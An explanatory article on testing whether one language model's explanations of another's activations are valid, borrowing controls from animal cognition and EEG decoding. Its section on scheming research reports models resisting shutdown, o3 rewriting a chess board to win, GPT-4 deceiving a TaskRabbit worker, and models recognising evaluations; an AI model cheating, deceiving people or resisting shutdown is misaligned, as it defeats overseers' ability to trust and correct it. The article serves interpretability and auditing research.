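# Testing whether one language model's explanation of another model's internals is valid

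## How one language model explains another, and what would make the explanation valid

A large language model produces text by computing with long lists of numbers that people can't interpret just by looking at them. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what a model has computed and how. They have begun to hand part of this work to other language models: they feed one model's internal numbers into another, ask a question about them and get an answer, both in English. The model they want explained is called the target model, and the one that writes the explanation is the explainer, which papers also call a verbalizer, a decoder or an oracle.

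The explainer's answers are fluent and often right, but that doesn't show they describe the target model's computation, because the explainer can reach a right answer in ways that have little to do with it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic used one such method in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The method found signs that a model thought a conversation was a test, or reasoned about how it would be graded, without writing so. They also concede that nobody can check such a finding against the truth, since a model's underlying beliefs are unobservable. Confidence in the finding therefore has to come from confidence in the method.

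### One sentence inside a target model

Given the sentence "My name is Alice", the target model first splits it into four tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each token and passes all four vectors through a stack of layers. The vector a layer produces for a token is called an activation. In a mid-sized model, each activation is a list of several thousand numbers.

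Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the sentence, and a small network called the MLP then transforms each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer ℓ as

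h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ [Attn(k) + MLP(k)], for k = 1 to ℓ,

where h(0) is the embedding. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

A middle-layer activation at "Alice" can hold several things: the word itself, the fact that "My name is" came before it, whatever the target associates with people called Alice, and some preparation for the next word. Information flows only forward through the text in these models, so an activation at "My" can hold nothing about Alice. Because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, traces of the input text tend to persist through many layers. This makes the input text easy to read from an activation, probably easier than anything the target has inferred from that text.

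### Ways of giving the explainer access

The least demanding method requires no training. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) run the target on a sentence and save one activation, say the one at "Alice" in layer 15. They then run the explainer, which may be the same model, on an unrelated prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". At a chosen layer, they replace the vector at the question mark with the saved activation and let the remaining layers run. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the next words should name whatever the saved vector represents. Other prompts can test for specific information. For example, "The capital of X is", with the activation of a country's name placed at X, tests whether the capital can be extracted from that activation. When they applied the technique layer by layer to the last token of "Alexander the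 Great", the outputs moved from Great Britain to the Great Depression and then to Alexander.

Moving the activation into a new prompt keeps out any further information from the original sentence. But the explainer's own layers keep computing after the patch and can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues explicitly state. Their method shows what the explainer can decode from the activation with the help of that later computation, but it doesn't guarantee that the activation itself stored all of it.

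Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, built a very similar tool at about the same time around the request "Please repeat the previous message", or a request to summarise it, with placeholder tokens where the message should be. In their experiments on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat they repeated the placeholder five times and overwrote all five copies with the activation at layer 3. They noticed that the model tended to keep writing after the content of the activation had run out. If the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have held the whole thought or only the name of the mountain. To tell these apart they gave each output word a relevancy score:

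score = P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word | prompt, earlier words).

The explainer would have written a word that scores near zero even without the activation. The score therefore separates the activation's influence from the explainer's tendency to continue its own sentences. This control is narrow, since a word can score high simply because the activation carries the input text.

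Both tools insert a vector from one layer where the model normally receives something different, so the output can degrade or lose content. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, call such methods brittle and train the explainer instead. They call the task of answering open-ended questions about activations LatentQA, and their training procedure Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Each training example begins with an instruction followed by an ordinary question, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" The researchers run the target on this text and record its activations. A separate language model writes questions and answers about how the assistant will behave, such as "How will the assistant speak?" with the answer "Like a pirate". The explainer starts as a copy of the target. The researchers take the activations of a whole stretch of tokens from the target's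 layer 15 and insert them at the explainer's layer 0. The explainer also receives the question, and it learns to produce the answer. The dataset has 16,732 examples: 4,670 about goals, 3,359 about personas and 8,703 about information given in the text.

Pan and colleagues saw early that the explainer could take a shortcut. If it receives the activations of the words "you are a pirate", it can read the word "pirate" off them. For some examples, they therefore withhold the instruction's activations and supply only those of the question about the sky, into which attention has already carried some trace of the pirate. The explainer must then find a subtler signal, but it is still recovering a fact about text in the target's input, because the dataset's correct answers come from that text.

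Activation oracles are the most general version of this idea so far. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the explainer a prompt like "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one question mark for each activation. After the explainer's second layer they add each activation to the vector at its placeholder, according to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where v is the target's activation, h is the vector already at the placeholder and ‖·‖ is length. The rescaling lets one oracle accept activations from any layer, or even differences between two activations, without separate calibration. It also means that the oracle receives the direction of the target's vector but not its length. The researchers chose to add instead of replace because replacement made activations grow excessively during training.

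Training uses about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answers questions about a system prompt (the standing instruction given to a chat model), using the LatentQA data. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about sentiment, language, truth and similar properties, adapted from seven existing classification datasets. In the third, it receives the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens from ordinary text or conversation and predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after them. This third kind needs no human labeling, so labeling doesn't limit the number of examples. When the oracle predicts the preceding tokens, it also directly practices recovering the target's input from the target's activations.

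Karvonen and colleagues instead want the oracle to uncover a model's secrets. They train it on activations from an ordinary model and then apply it, with no further training, to copies that have been fine-tuned to have a secret. One copy plays a word game in which it gives hints towards a secret word but never states it. They take activations from a prompt that doesn't contain the word and ask the oracle to name it. The oracle was right 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. They point out that this task requires information absent from the input text, which none of the training tasks did.

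There are three other kinds of explanation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains an activation without being asked a question about it. One model turns the activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to make the rebuilt activation close to the original, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions beyond a rough starting set. Written labels describe a component of the target model, either a neuron or a feature (a pattern in the activations that corresponds to some concept). A language model looks at passages of text on which the component is most active and writes a phrase for what they have in common. An interpretability agent is a language model that plans and runs its own experiments on a target and writes up what it finds. It can use the other methods as tools. For example, Fraser-Taliente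 and colleagues gave an agent NLAs and asked it to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did.

### What the explanation has to get right

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) use a term from philosophy, "privileged information", for what an explainer should provide. This is information about a model that an auditor can get by inspecting its internal states but not by reading its input or prompting it. An explainer that only restates the input gives the auditor nothing new.

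This standard is demanding if taken strictly, and experiments in this area often use a looser one. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people and tested whether an oracle could extract the facts. The same targets gave over 80 per cent of the facts correctly when asked open-ended questions. The facts were privileged only in the sense that the prompt contained just a name and the oracle had never seen the biographies. That is good enough for testing the method, but an auditor with a real model would want more, because they could get such facts by asking the model.

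The other standard is faithfulness. Barez and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which look reasonable to a person, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model computed. An explanation of an activation is faithful if it correctly describes the activation's role in producing the output.

Suppose an explainer receives the activation at "Alice" and outputs, "The model takes the speaker to be Canadian and is about to mention Canada." People treat three separate claims here as one, but each needs its own evidence.

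One is that the information is present, meaning that Canada can be recovered from something in the activation. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. Even a successful probe is ambiguous evidence, because a powerful enough probe may compute the property from other information in the vector. Barez and colleagues distinguish between what is computable from a representation and what is encoded in it, and they advise using the simplest probe that works. A language model is far more complex than that. Anthropic gives an example in its short account of activation oracles. A target may have registered several facts about a user without ever combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle that has learned to predict demographics could combine them itself, and its answer would then be correct about the user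 but wrong about what the target had concluded.

A further claim is that the target uses the information. Activations contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, so finding the country in an activation doesn't show that the target uses it. To show that, researchers have to intervene. They can erase the direction in the activation that encodes the country and see whether the output changes, or copy that part of the activation into a run on another sentence and see whether the output shifts towards Canada. If erasing the direction changes nothing, the target may still use the information, because it may have a second copy elsewhere.

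The strongest claim is that the explanation correctly describes how the model uses the information. If Canada were in the activation but later layers used it only to choose the spelling "colour", the explanation above would name the right country but misdescribe its role. The explainer would still pass a benchmark whose only question was "What country is Alice from?" Most of the question-answering tests that Li and Karvonen and their colleagues run have this form, so even a perfect score on them would be evidence only about whether the information is present, not about whether later layers use it or whether the explanation describes that use correctly.

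### Routes to a right answer

A correct answer must also come from the right source, and Li and colleagues' opening example shows that it could come from many others. Somebody gives the explainer an activation that the target computed on "My name is Alice", asks which country Alice is from, and gets the correct answer. To make this concrete, suppose the target has learned from its training data that a certain Alice comes from Canada.

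The explainer may have read its answer from the target's activations. In that case, the target added information about Canada to the residual stream when it processed the name, and the explainer turned that information into a word. The answer explains the target's internals only if it was produced this way.

The explainer may instead have recovered the input text, "My name is Alice", from the activation and reasoned from that, which researchers call text inversion. Here the text alone isn't enough, since it mentions no country. If the sentence had been "My name is Alice and I grew up in Toronto", recovering it would have been enough, and the auditor could have got the same answer by showing the sentence to any chatbot. The answer would have depended on the target only in that its activation preserved the text. Li and colleagues find that explainers can pass some of the standard tests this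 way.

With the shorter sentence, text inversion works only if the explainer adds its own knowledge. The explainer recovers the name, then uses what it learned about the same Alice from its own training data. This is hard to detect in the usual set-up, where the explainer is a copy of the target. Both copies have learned the same facts, so the explainer would give the same answer from its own memory as from the target's activation, and the answer is no evidence of which source it used. The two sources can give different answers only when the models have learned different things.

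An explainer can also get answers right by guessing. It can guess a person's nationality from their name, for example. Many questions have only a handful of likely answers, so a model that always picks the most common one will be right some of the time. Scoring rules can raise the odds further. In the usual evaluation of Patchscopes, researchers patch the same activation into every layer of the explainer in turn, collect one output per layer, and count the item as correct if the answer appears in any of them. Li and colleagues suspect that this accounts for a few of the better scores they saw on favourite sports and board games, where few answers are possible. Readers also can't tell from an answer's wording whether it is a guess. Karvonen and colleagues write that their oracles, which were not trained to express uncertainty, frequently answer even when confidence is low.

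Finally, the auditor's own expectations can shape the explanation. The question "Is Alice from Canada?" already contains the answer the auditor has in mind, and "What is the model hiding about Alice?" presupposes that it is hiding something. The auditor also picks the layer, the tokens and the phrasing, and may try several before settling on one. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of their secret-keeping tests and reported results for the better one, which they chose using a separate validation set with known answers. An auditor of a new model has no such set, and would naturally keep the prompt whose answers make sense. Expectations can also affect how the auditor interprets an explanation. Because NLA explanations often contain invented details (confabulation), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them for themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. They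 found that recurring claims are more likely to be true, which makes this practice reasonable, but the auditor still has to decide what counts as the theme. An interpretability agent can also have expectations, including some based on what it remembers of published work about the model it is studying.

A single answer can combine these routes. An explainer might recover the name from the activation, use a faint trace of the target's knowledge to narrow the country to two candidates, and choose between them based on the question's wording.

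## Controls developed for animals and brains

An auditor can't tell from an explanation's wording where it came from. Psychologists studying clever animals have much the same problem, as do neuroscientists whose software guesses from a brain recording what somebody was looking at. In both fields, impressive results have turned out to have dull causes. Researchers learned to design experiments in which the interesting cause and the dull one would lead to different results, and most of these designs can also be used to test explainers.

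### A horse, some apes and the people asking the questions

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping the answers with his hoof, and a commission of experts seemed to confirm it. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried questioners who didn't know the answers, and Hans failed. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, write that Hans had been reading cues in the questioner's posture, whereas Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, mention his trainer's breathing.

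Pfungst's test worked whatever the cue was. In the earlier demonstrations, the questioner always expected the correct answer, so more correct answers wouldn't have shown whether Hans was responding to the correct answer or the expected one. Pfungst separated the two by using questioners who didn't know the answer. The cues didn't require cheating, since Hans's owner gave them without knowing it. An auditor can copy the design by leaving the questions to someone who doesn't know what the target is hiding.

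In blind testing, the people who handle the subject or score its responses don't know which response would support the hypothesis. A handler who knew could give the expected answer away to the subject, and a scorer who knew could read it into an ambiguous response.

Ape language research in the 1960s and 1970s had trouble with unintended prompting and overly generous interpretation, as Summerfield and colleagues recount. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She could have been coining a compound word or signing separately for the water and the bird, and the Gardners had a strong incentive to prefer the first reading. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and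 his trainers. When he reviewed the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. He also asked whether Nim was making sentences or just producing signs for food and tickles in any order until he got a treat. Nim's most famous "sentence" is 16 signs long and consists of repeated requests for an orange.

Terrace counted every utterance, including the dull ones, and asked what a subject with no grammar would have produced. The equivalent for an explainer is to score all of its explanations, using a judge that doesn't know which target each came from, and to work out how many would match their targets by chance.

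Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think that research on AI scheming has repeated these mistakes. They use "scheming" to mean that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They argue that the studies rely on anecdotes, lack hypotheses and control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and draw conclusions that go beyond the results. One anecdote they cite is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived him into solving a CAPTCHA. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, and a researcher did the browsing.

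The clearest example of a missing control is in Summerfield and colleagues' discussion of shutdown experiments. In these experiments, a model receives instructions both to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, in which the model has instructions to recommend one dessert and information that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, the shutdown result reflects contradictory instructions and has little to do with self-preservation.

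They accept some of the evidence for scheming and don't argue that AI systems are incapable of it. In one study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its chess games against a strong opponent, and they think the claim that it often cheats is warranted. The resemblance to ape research doesn't by itself refute the findings on scheming, because a field can have the same biases as a failed one and still be right. Their criticism of a finding is convincing only if someone can name the control that was missing.

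Models can tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary conversations better than chance, and researchers have described this as the models knowing when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues compare that description to saying that an image classifier knows whether its computer is indoors because it can recognise indoor scenes. An explainer that writes ordinary English will use words like "thinks" and "suspects" by default, so those words aren't evidence that the model believes it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld make this objection to the NLA findings on evaluation awareness, arguing that a state that merely registered how artificial a prompt looked would respond to the same changes in the prompt. An auditor should therefore decide, before looking at explanations, what result would favour "believes it is in a test" over "has recognised the format of a test".

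People also give fluent explanations of things that didn't happen. In a 2005 experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then on some trials secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one and asked for reasons. Many participants didn't notice the swap and explained a choice they hadn't made, an effect called choice blindness. When the researchers later compared the wording of these explanations with explanations of real choices, they found few systematic differences. The experiment shows that coherence is not a reliable test of accuracy, which the researchers could establish only because they had their own record of the original choice. It doesn't show that people invent all their reasons. In a 2021 study, Rebouillat and colleagues found that reports drew on both internal evidence and external feedback,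 and that misleading feedback mattered more when the internal evidence was weak. An explainer may behave similarly, relying most on the auditor's question when the activation provides the least information. To check, the auditor can secretly swap the activation, keep the question the same and see whether the answer changes.

### New stimuli and the preference for simple mechanisms

A subject can also succeed without any help from people, by learning the test items instead of the ability. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate language models should learn from animal cognition, and they describe several cases, including a 1967 experiment with chimpanzees. The chimpanzees saw a sample picture and, after a short delay, had to pick the matching one from several others. They were right more than 90 per cent of the time. Further control conditions showed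 that they had learned 17 separate rules about what to choose in which situation, rather than how to match pictures.

Testing with new stimuli shows whether an animal has memorised associations or learned a general rule, because memorised associations don't apply to a picture it has never seen. The number of training items also affects which strategy the animal uses. Pigeons trained on a matching task with 24 stimuli memorised associations, while pigeons trained with up to 768 switched to a general rule, although the task was otherwise identical. An explainer should likewise be tested on targets, hidden properties and kinds of question that weren't in its training, as in Karvonen and colleagues' tests on models with secrets.

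A control can introduce a new confound. Brannon and Terrace (2000) tested whether macaques could judge the number of items in a picture. A monkey might go by the total dark area instead, so they held the area constant. But then pictures with more items had smaller items, and the monkey could go by size, so they varied size as well. Rane and colleagues explain that the experimenters needed seven sets of stimuli to control for the possible ways of succeeding without using number. Similarly, an auditor can delete a revealing word from the target's input but leave a pronoun or a place name that reveals just as much.

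Many of these experiments are based on Morgan's Canon, the rule that one should not explain behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. In practice, this usually means ruling out associative learning, in which an animal links stimuli, actions and rewards without reasoning about them. The rule has been useful for suggesting alternative explanations to test, but it is a much more doubtful way to decide between explanations.

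One objection is that researchers often treat the associative account as the null hypothesis, which stands until somebody refutes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* points out that a statistical null hypothesis has this default status because of how experiments and inferential statistics work, with a test statistic that reflects the expected noise. The associative account has no such basis. Andrews and Huss (2014) say that a sceptic must explain why the sceptical hypothesis should be the default. A preference for one account needs its own grounds, such as better predictions or independent evidence.

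The rule can also make researchers miss real abilities. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives the example of dogs searching for hidden objects. An experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and then shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to find the reward, and early studies concluded that they can't keep track of things they can't see. Later work suggested that the moving container had distracted them, and other measures indicate that they do have the ability. Similarly, an explainer that fails to report a secret might have been given the wrong layer or a badly phrased question, so its failure doesn't show that the target has no secret.

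It isn't clear which mechanism is simpler for explainers. Text inversion requires the explainer to recover a sentence and reason from it, while reading a country directly from the activation might take one step. Morgan's Canon could then favour direct reading, which is the claim that needs checking. Independent evidence, of the kind the encyclopedia recommends, is a better reason to take text inversion seriously: activations retain a lot of the input text, and oracle training includes practice at recovering it.

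### Five principles and a test of GPT-4o

Rane and colleagues draw five principles from animal research. Researchers should design controls as if they wanted to prove themselves wrong, check that results hold when the stimuli change, and study the kinds of errors a subject makes as well as how many. They should also separate claims about behaviour from claims about mechanism, and "meet the organism where it is" by using tasks that don't put it at an irrelevant disadvantage.

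An explainer's errors are particularly useful for working out how it gets its answers. If it answers "American" whenever it is wrong about Alice's country, it is probably guessing the most common answer. If its wrong answers fit a more famous Alice, it is probably using its own knowledge.

Rane and colleagues borrow the word "functional" from animal research to describe behaviour whose mechanism has not been established. Adult meerkats give young pups injured prey and do so less as the pups grow older. Most definitions of teaching require the teacher to represent what the pupil knows, and nobody has established that meerkats do this, so researchers call the behaviour functional teaching. An explainer that answers correctly in tests could likewise be called a functional explainer until somebody shows where its answers come from.

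Their case study is about transitive inference, which means inferring "A is greater than C" from "A is greater than B" and "B is greater than C". Many animals seem to make such inferences. Allen (2006) describes the dispute over whether they reason or respond to associations, and notes that researchers refined the associative accounts on a simple task with five items. It remained unclear whether those accounts would work for a primate group with scores of ranked individuals.

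Rane and colleagues gave the task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On simple questions with a few letters, its accuracy was 1.00. They then gave it six linked pairs made from seven items and asked about every combination, sometimes writing "bigger than" and sometimes ">". Accuracy was 0.97 when the items were animals in their real order of size, 0.92 when they were random strings and 0.78 when they were animals in reverse order. The reversed pairs contradict what the model learned about animals, which is probably why it did worse on them than on meaningless strings. An auditor can test an explainer the same way, by choosing activations whose content contradicts common knowledge.

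The last version removed the comparison words and copied a procedure for animals. Seven unrelated words were placed in a hidden order. In each trial, the model saw two words that were neighbours in that order, chose one and was told whether it was correct. Each of the six neighbouring pairs came up ten times, and GPT-4o learned the pairs within three to five trials. On pairs it had never seen together, such as the second and sixth words, its accuracy was 0.40, where guessing would give 0.50.

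Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a general ability for transitive inference. Their data show that its success depended on wording, which a single benchmark score of 1.00 would have hidden. The data support the stronger conclusion less well, because the final task differed from the others in several ways at once. By their own fifth principle, the format might have been the obstacle, as the container was for the dogs.

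### Decoding brains, real and imagined

In neural decoding, neuroscientists might record a person's brain activity while the person looks at pictures, and train a program to tell from the recording what each picture showed. If the program does better than chance, the recording contains information about the pictures. This doesn't show that the brain uses that information, because the program can combine signals that no part of the brain combines.

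Researchers can easily test whether a unit matters to an artificial network by removing it. *Much Easier Said Than Done* examined four image-recognition networks, using probes to find the units that distinguished most sharply between categories. Removing these units caused only small losses in accuracy, and only in some cases. A unit's selectivity combined with its average activity was a better predictor of the damage. An explainer's description may likewise include information that is present in an activation but that the target model doesn't use.

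A decoder's accuracy may also be inflated if it is trained and tested on responses to the same stimuli. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) examined a popular dataset of EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Ten people each saw 72 pictures 72 times. The pictures came from six categories, such as human faces and fruit or vegetables. Researchers usually split the recordings at random into a training set and a test set, so each recording appeared in only one set but every picture appeared in both. A program could therefore learn the response to one picture of a banana, recognise it in the test and be scored as having decoded "fruit or vegetable". The study found this problem in 18 of the 19 papers that used the dataset.

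To measure it, they tested each trained program on new recordings of familiar pictures and on recordings of pictures it had not been trained on. The best performer, a neural network called ADCNN, scored 51.26 per cent on familiar pictures and 43.32 per cent on new ones. Chance is about 17 per cent with six categories, so most of its above-chance accuracy carried over to new pictures.

Kilgallen and colleagues then sorted the pictures into twelve invented categories of six, taking one picture from each real category so that the members of a group had nothing in common. Chance was 8.3 per cent. ADCNN scored 19.50 per cent on familiar pictures, more than twice chance, and 8.49 per cent on new ones. All 14 programs they tried did better than chance on familiar pictures and fell to about chance on new ones. The researchers remark that the same method could produce evidence for extrasensory perception.

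The danger for explainers is similar, because a single sentence yields an activation for every token at every layer. If developers split the activations at random, activations from the same sentence end up in both the training and test sets. Developers should split by sentence, and also by fact when the question is about facts.

EEG-to-text systems resemble explainers even more closely, because a pretrained language model writes their output. People read sentences while wearing EEG electrodes, an encoder converts the signals into vectors, and the language model turns these into text. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced the EEG signals with random numbers in training, in testing or in both. They also examined teacher forcing, which earlier studies had used in their evaluations. With teacher forcing, the system receives the correct preceding words at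 each step, whatever it wrote itself, and only has to supply the next one. The table gives BLEU-1 scores for systems using two language models, BART and T5. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | BART, with teacher forcing | BART, without | T5, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 | 16.64 |
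| EEG | noise | 39.34 | 13.87 | 15.42 |
| noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 | 15.95 |
| noise | noise | 39.69 | 14.22 | 15.54 |

Teacher forcing nearly triples BART's score, and the brain signals add nothing to it. Without teacher forcing, the BART system trained on EEG was given the EEG of someone reading a lukewarm film review, and it produced a sentence about someone's election to the House of Representatives in 1946. T5 scored about one point higher with real signals than with noise, and Jo and colleagues found a similar gap with a second combination of reading tasks. T5 may have picked up a little from the EEG, but far too little to be useful.

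Training and testing on noise shows how high a system can score with no information about the brain, while training on EEG and testing on noise shows whether the finished system responds to its input at all. An auditor can easily run the second test on a finished explainer by giving it random vectors or activations from an unrelated text. Asking an explainer questions that already contain most of the answer is the counterpart of teacher forcing.

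*A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) recommends noise baselines, evaluation without teacher forcing, and confidence intervals for all comparisons. But passing a noise test can also be misleading. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), Zhang, Bao and colleagues confirmed on the usual reading data that eight models did no better with EEG than with noise. They then recorded two people who repeatedly imagined saying the same sentences, and scored each system by the correlation between its vector for the EEG and a vector for the sentence. In this test, EEG did help, with one system scoring 14.92 per cent with EEG and 5.96 per cent with noise.

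Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that EEG contains decodable language. But they separated training and test data by recording session, and in at least one analysis the test sentences also occurred in training, which is the set-up Kilgallen and colleagues warn about. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the repeated sentences with new ones, the same system's score dropped to 6.03, practically the noise level. They attribute the drop to the instability of EEG, which repetition helps to average out. One would also expect a drop if the system had learned to recognise particular sentences.

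An explainer would pass a noise test just by recovering the target's input text, since random vectors contain no text to recover. The test can detect an explainer that ignores the activation, but it can't show which part of the activation's content an explainer used.

### Random labels as a measure of memorising

A probe can do well because the activation makes some property easy to read or because the probe is powerful enough to learn the answers by heart. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell how much of the second is going on. Suppose the real task is to predict each word's part of speech from its activation. For the control task, they give every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set and keep it fixed, so that "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" always as a preposition. These labels reflect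 nothing about language. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word and remembering its label. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In an invented example, a small probe scores 95 per cent on parts of speech and 70 per cent on the random labels, so its selectivity is 25 points. A larger probe scores 97 and 92 per cent, so its selectivity is 5 points. The larger probe's 97 per cent is weak evidence that the activations represent parts of speech in an accessible form, because that probe can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary. The small probe's 95 per cent is better evidence, although a researcher who compared only accuracy would choose the larger probe.

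The invented picture categories use a similar idea, but one can't simply subtract ADCNN's 19.50 per cent on them from its 51.26 per cent on the real task, because the real task had six possible answers and the invented one had twelve. Hewitt and Liang avoid this problem by using the same labels in both tasks. They also want words to recur between training and test because their control task measures memory, whereas Kilgallen and colleagues used new pictures to remove the influence of memory.

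To apply the method to an explainer, a developer could train a second copy on the same activations with randomly reassigned answers and measure how well it learns them. High accuracy would mean that the explainer's good results on familiar items are weak evidence that its explanations are valid. Low accuracy would be less reassuring than it is for a probe, which starts with no knowledge. A language model already knows many facts from its own training, and random answers don't measure how much those facts help it answer real questions.

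### Where the comparison is weak

Auditors have a large advantage over Pfungst because they can copy a target model, run it again on the same input and get practically the same activations. They can also change one fact in the copy, or one number in one activation, and leave the rest alone. Animals get tired, learn from the test and differ from one another. Human recordings vary too. Zhang and colleagues found that recordings of one person resembled each other more when they were close in time than when they came from different days, and that whether the sentence was the same made only a small difference. Animal researchers often test the same dog under two conditions because no two dogs are alike, but the dog still remembers the first condition. Auditors can avoid this problem by running each condition on a fresh copy of the model. They therefore have little reason to stop at controls that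 psychologists used because they had nothing better.

An explainer is harder to test than Hans was. Hans needed someone present who knew the answer, but an explainer may have learned it in training, so keeping every person in the experiment blind isn't enough. Without a cue, Hans tapped the wrong number, and anyone who did the sum could see the error. An explainer with no evidence can still write a plausible sentence, because it was trained to produce plausible text. If that sentence describes the beliefs of a model in actual use, there is no known answer to check it against. Researchers can run these controls on models in which they have planted a known secret, but they then have to assume that the explainer works the same way on models in which nobody planted one.

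## Could the explanation have been written from the input text alone?

Text inversion can pass a noise test, so researchers need a control for the input text to detect it. In the text-only baseline, they ask the same question of a model that sees the target model's input but none of its activations.

1. Pick a text and a question. One of Li and colleagues' items pairs the fragment "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" with a question about the official currency.
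2. Run the target on the text, save its activations and give them to the explainer along with the question.
3. Give the text and the question, both in words, to a model that receives no activations.
4. Score both sets of answers by the same rule.
5. Compare them item by item.

The text-only model should have as much knowledge as the explainer. Otherwise, it could do worse just because it lacks information about, for example, the New Zealand dollar. The safest choice is the model the researchers made the explainer from.

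### Six kinds of fact

Li and colleagues ran this baseline on a set of questions that earlier studies had used to show that explainers work. Each text mentions something, such as a country or an athlete, and the explainer has to supply a related fact. They tested an explainer fine-tuned with LIT, which received the activations of every token in the text, and Patchscopes, which received only the last token's. The chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B each served as target, explainer and text-only baseline. They measured the explainers' accuracy with activations from each of layers 1 to 15 and averaged the results.

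| Fact asked for (number of questions) | Llama: LIT | Llama: Patchscopes | Llama: text only | Ministral: LIT | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency (128) | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Food's country (36) | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position (1,344) | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport (1,088) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
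| Product's company (864) | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation (176) | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The model without activations ties with the fine-tuned explainer on Llama and beats it by 7 points on Ministral, while Patchscopes is far behind on both. The model without activations should have done worse if these questions required information from inside the target.

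The tie on Llama depends partly on how the scores are averaged. The averages give 36 questions about food the same weight as 1,344 about playing positions. If every question counted equally, the fine-tuned explainer would score about 0.71 on Llama against the baseline's 0.66, and about 0.66 on Ministral against the baseline's 0.69. Its lead on Llama comes entirely from the two athlete categories, where Li and colleagues also find it statistically significant. This lead could mean that the explainer extracts information about athletes from Llama's activations that isn't in the text, but the scoring rules could also explain a lead of this size, and on Ministral the baseline is ahead on sports by 5 points.

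An answer counts as correct if the expected word appears in its first 20 tokens. This favours the fine-tuned explainer, which learned to answer briefly during training. A chat model that gets only the text often begins with a preamble and can use up the 20 tokens before it reaches the answer. Li and colleagues think that such models would do better if they were allowed more tokens.

Patchscopes is usually scored as correct if any layer of the explainer gives the right answer, so on Llama it has 32 chances per question. A model that guesses right 2 per cent of the time would succeed on 1 − 0.98³², or 48 per cent, of questions if its guesses were independent. Real guesses overlap, so the benefit is smaller. To measure it, Li and colleagues asked Llama each question 32 times without activations. The questions were about people to whom they had randomly assigned favourite sports and board games.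 Llama's accuracy was 0.19 on both topics, while Patchscopes with activations reached 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games, so most of its apparent success needed no access to the target.

Patchscopes therefore scores poorly in the table even under a generous rule. Its scores are also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same jobs one after another instead of in parallel, its average on Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

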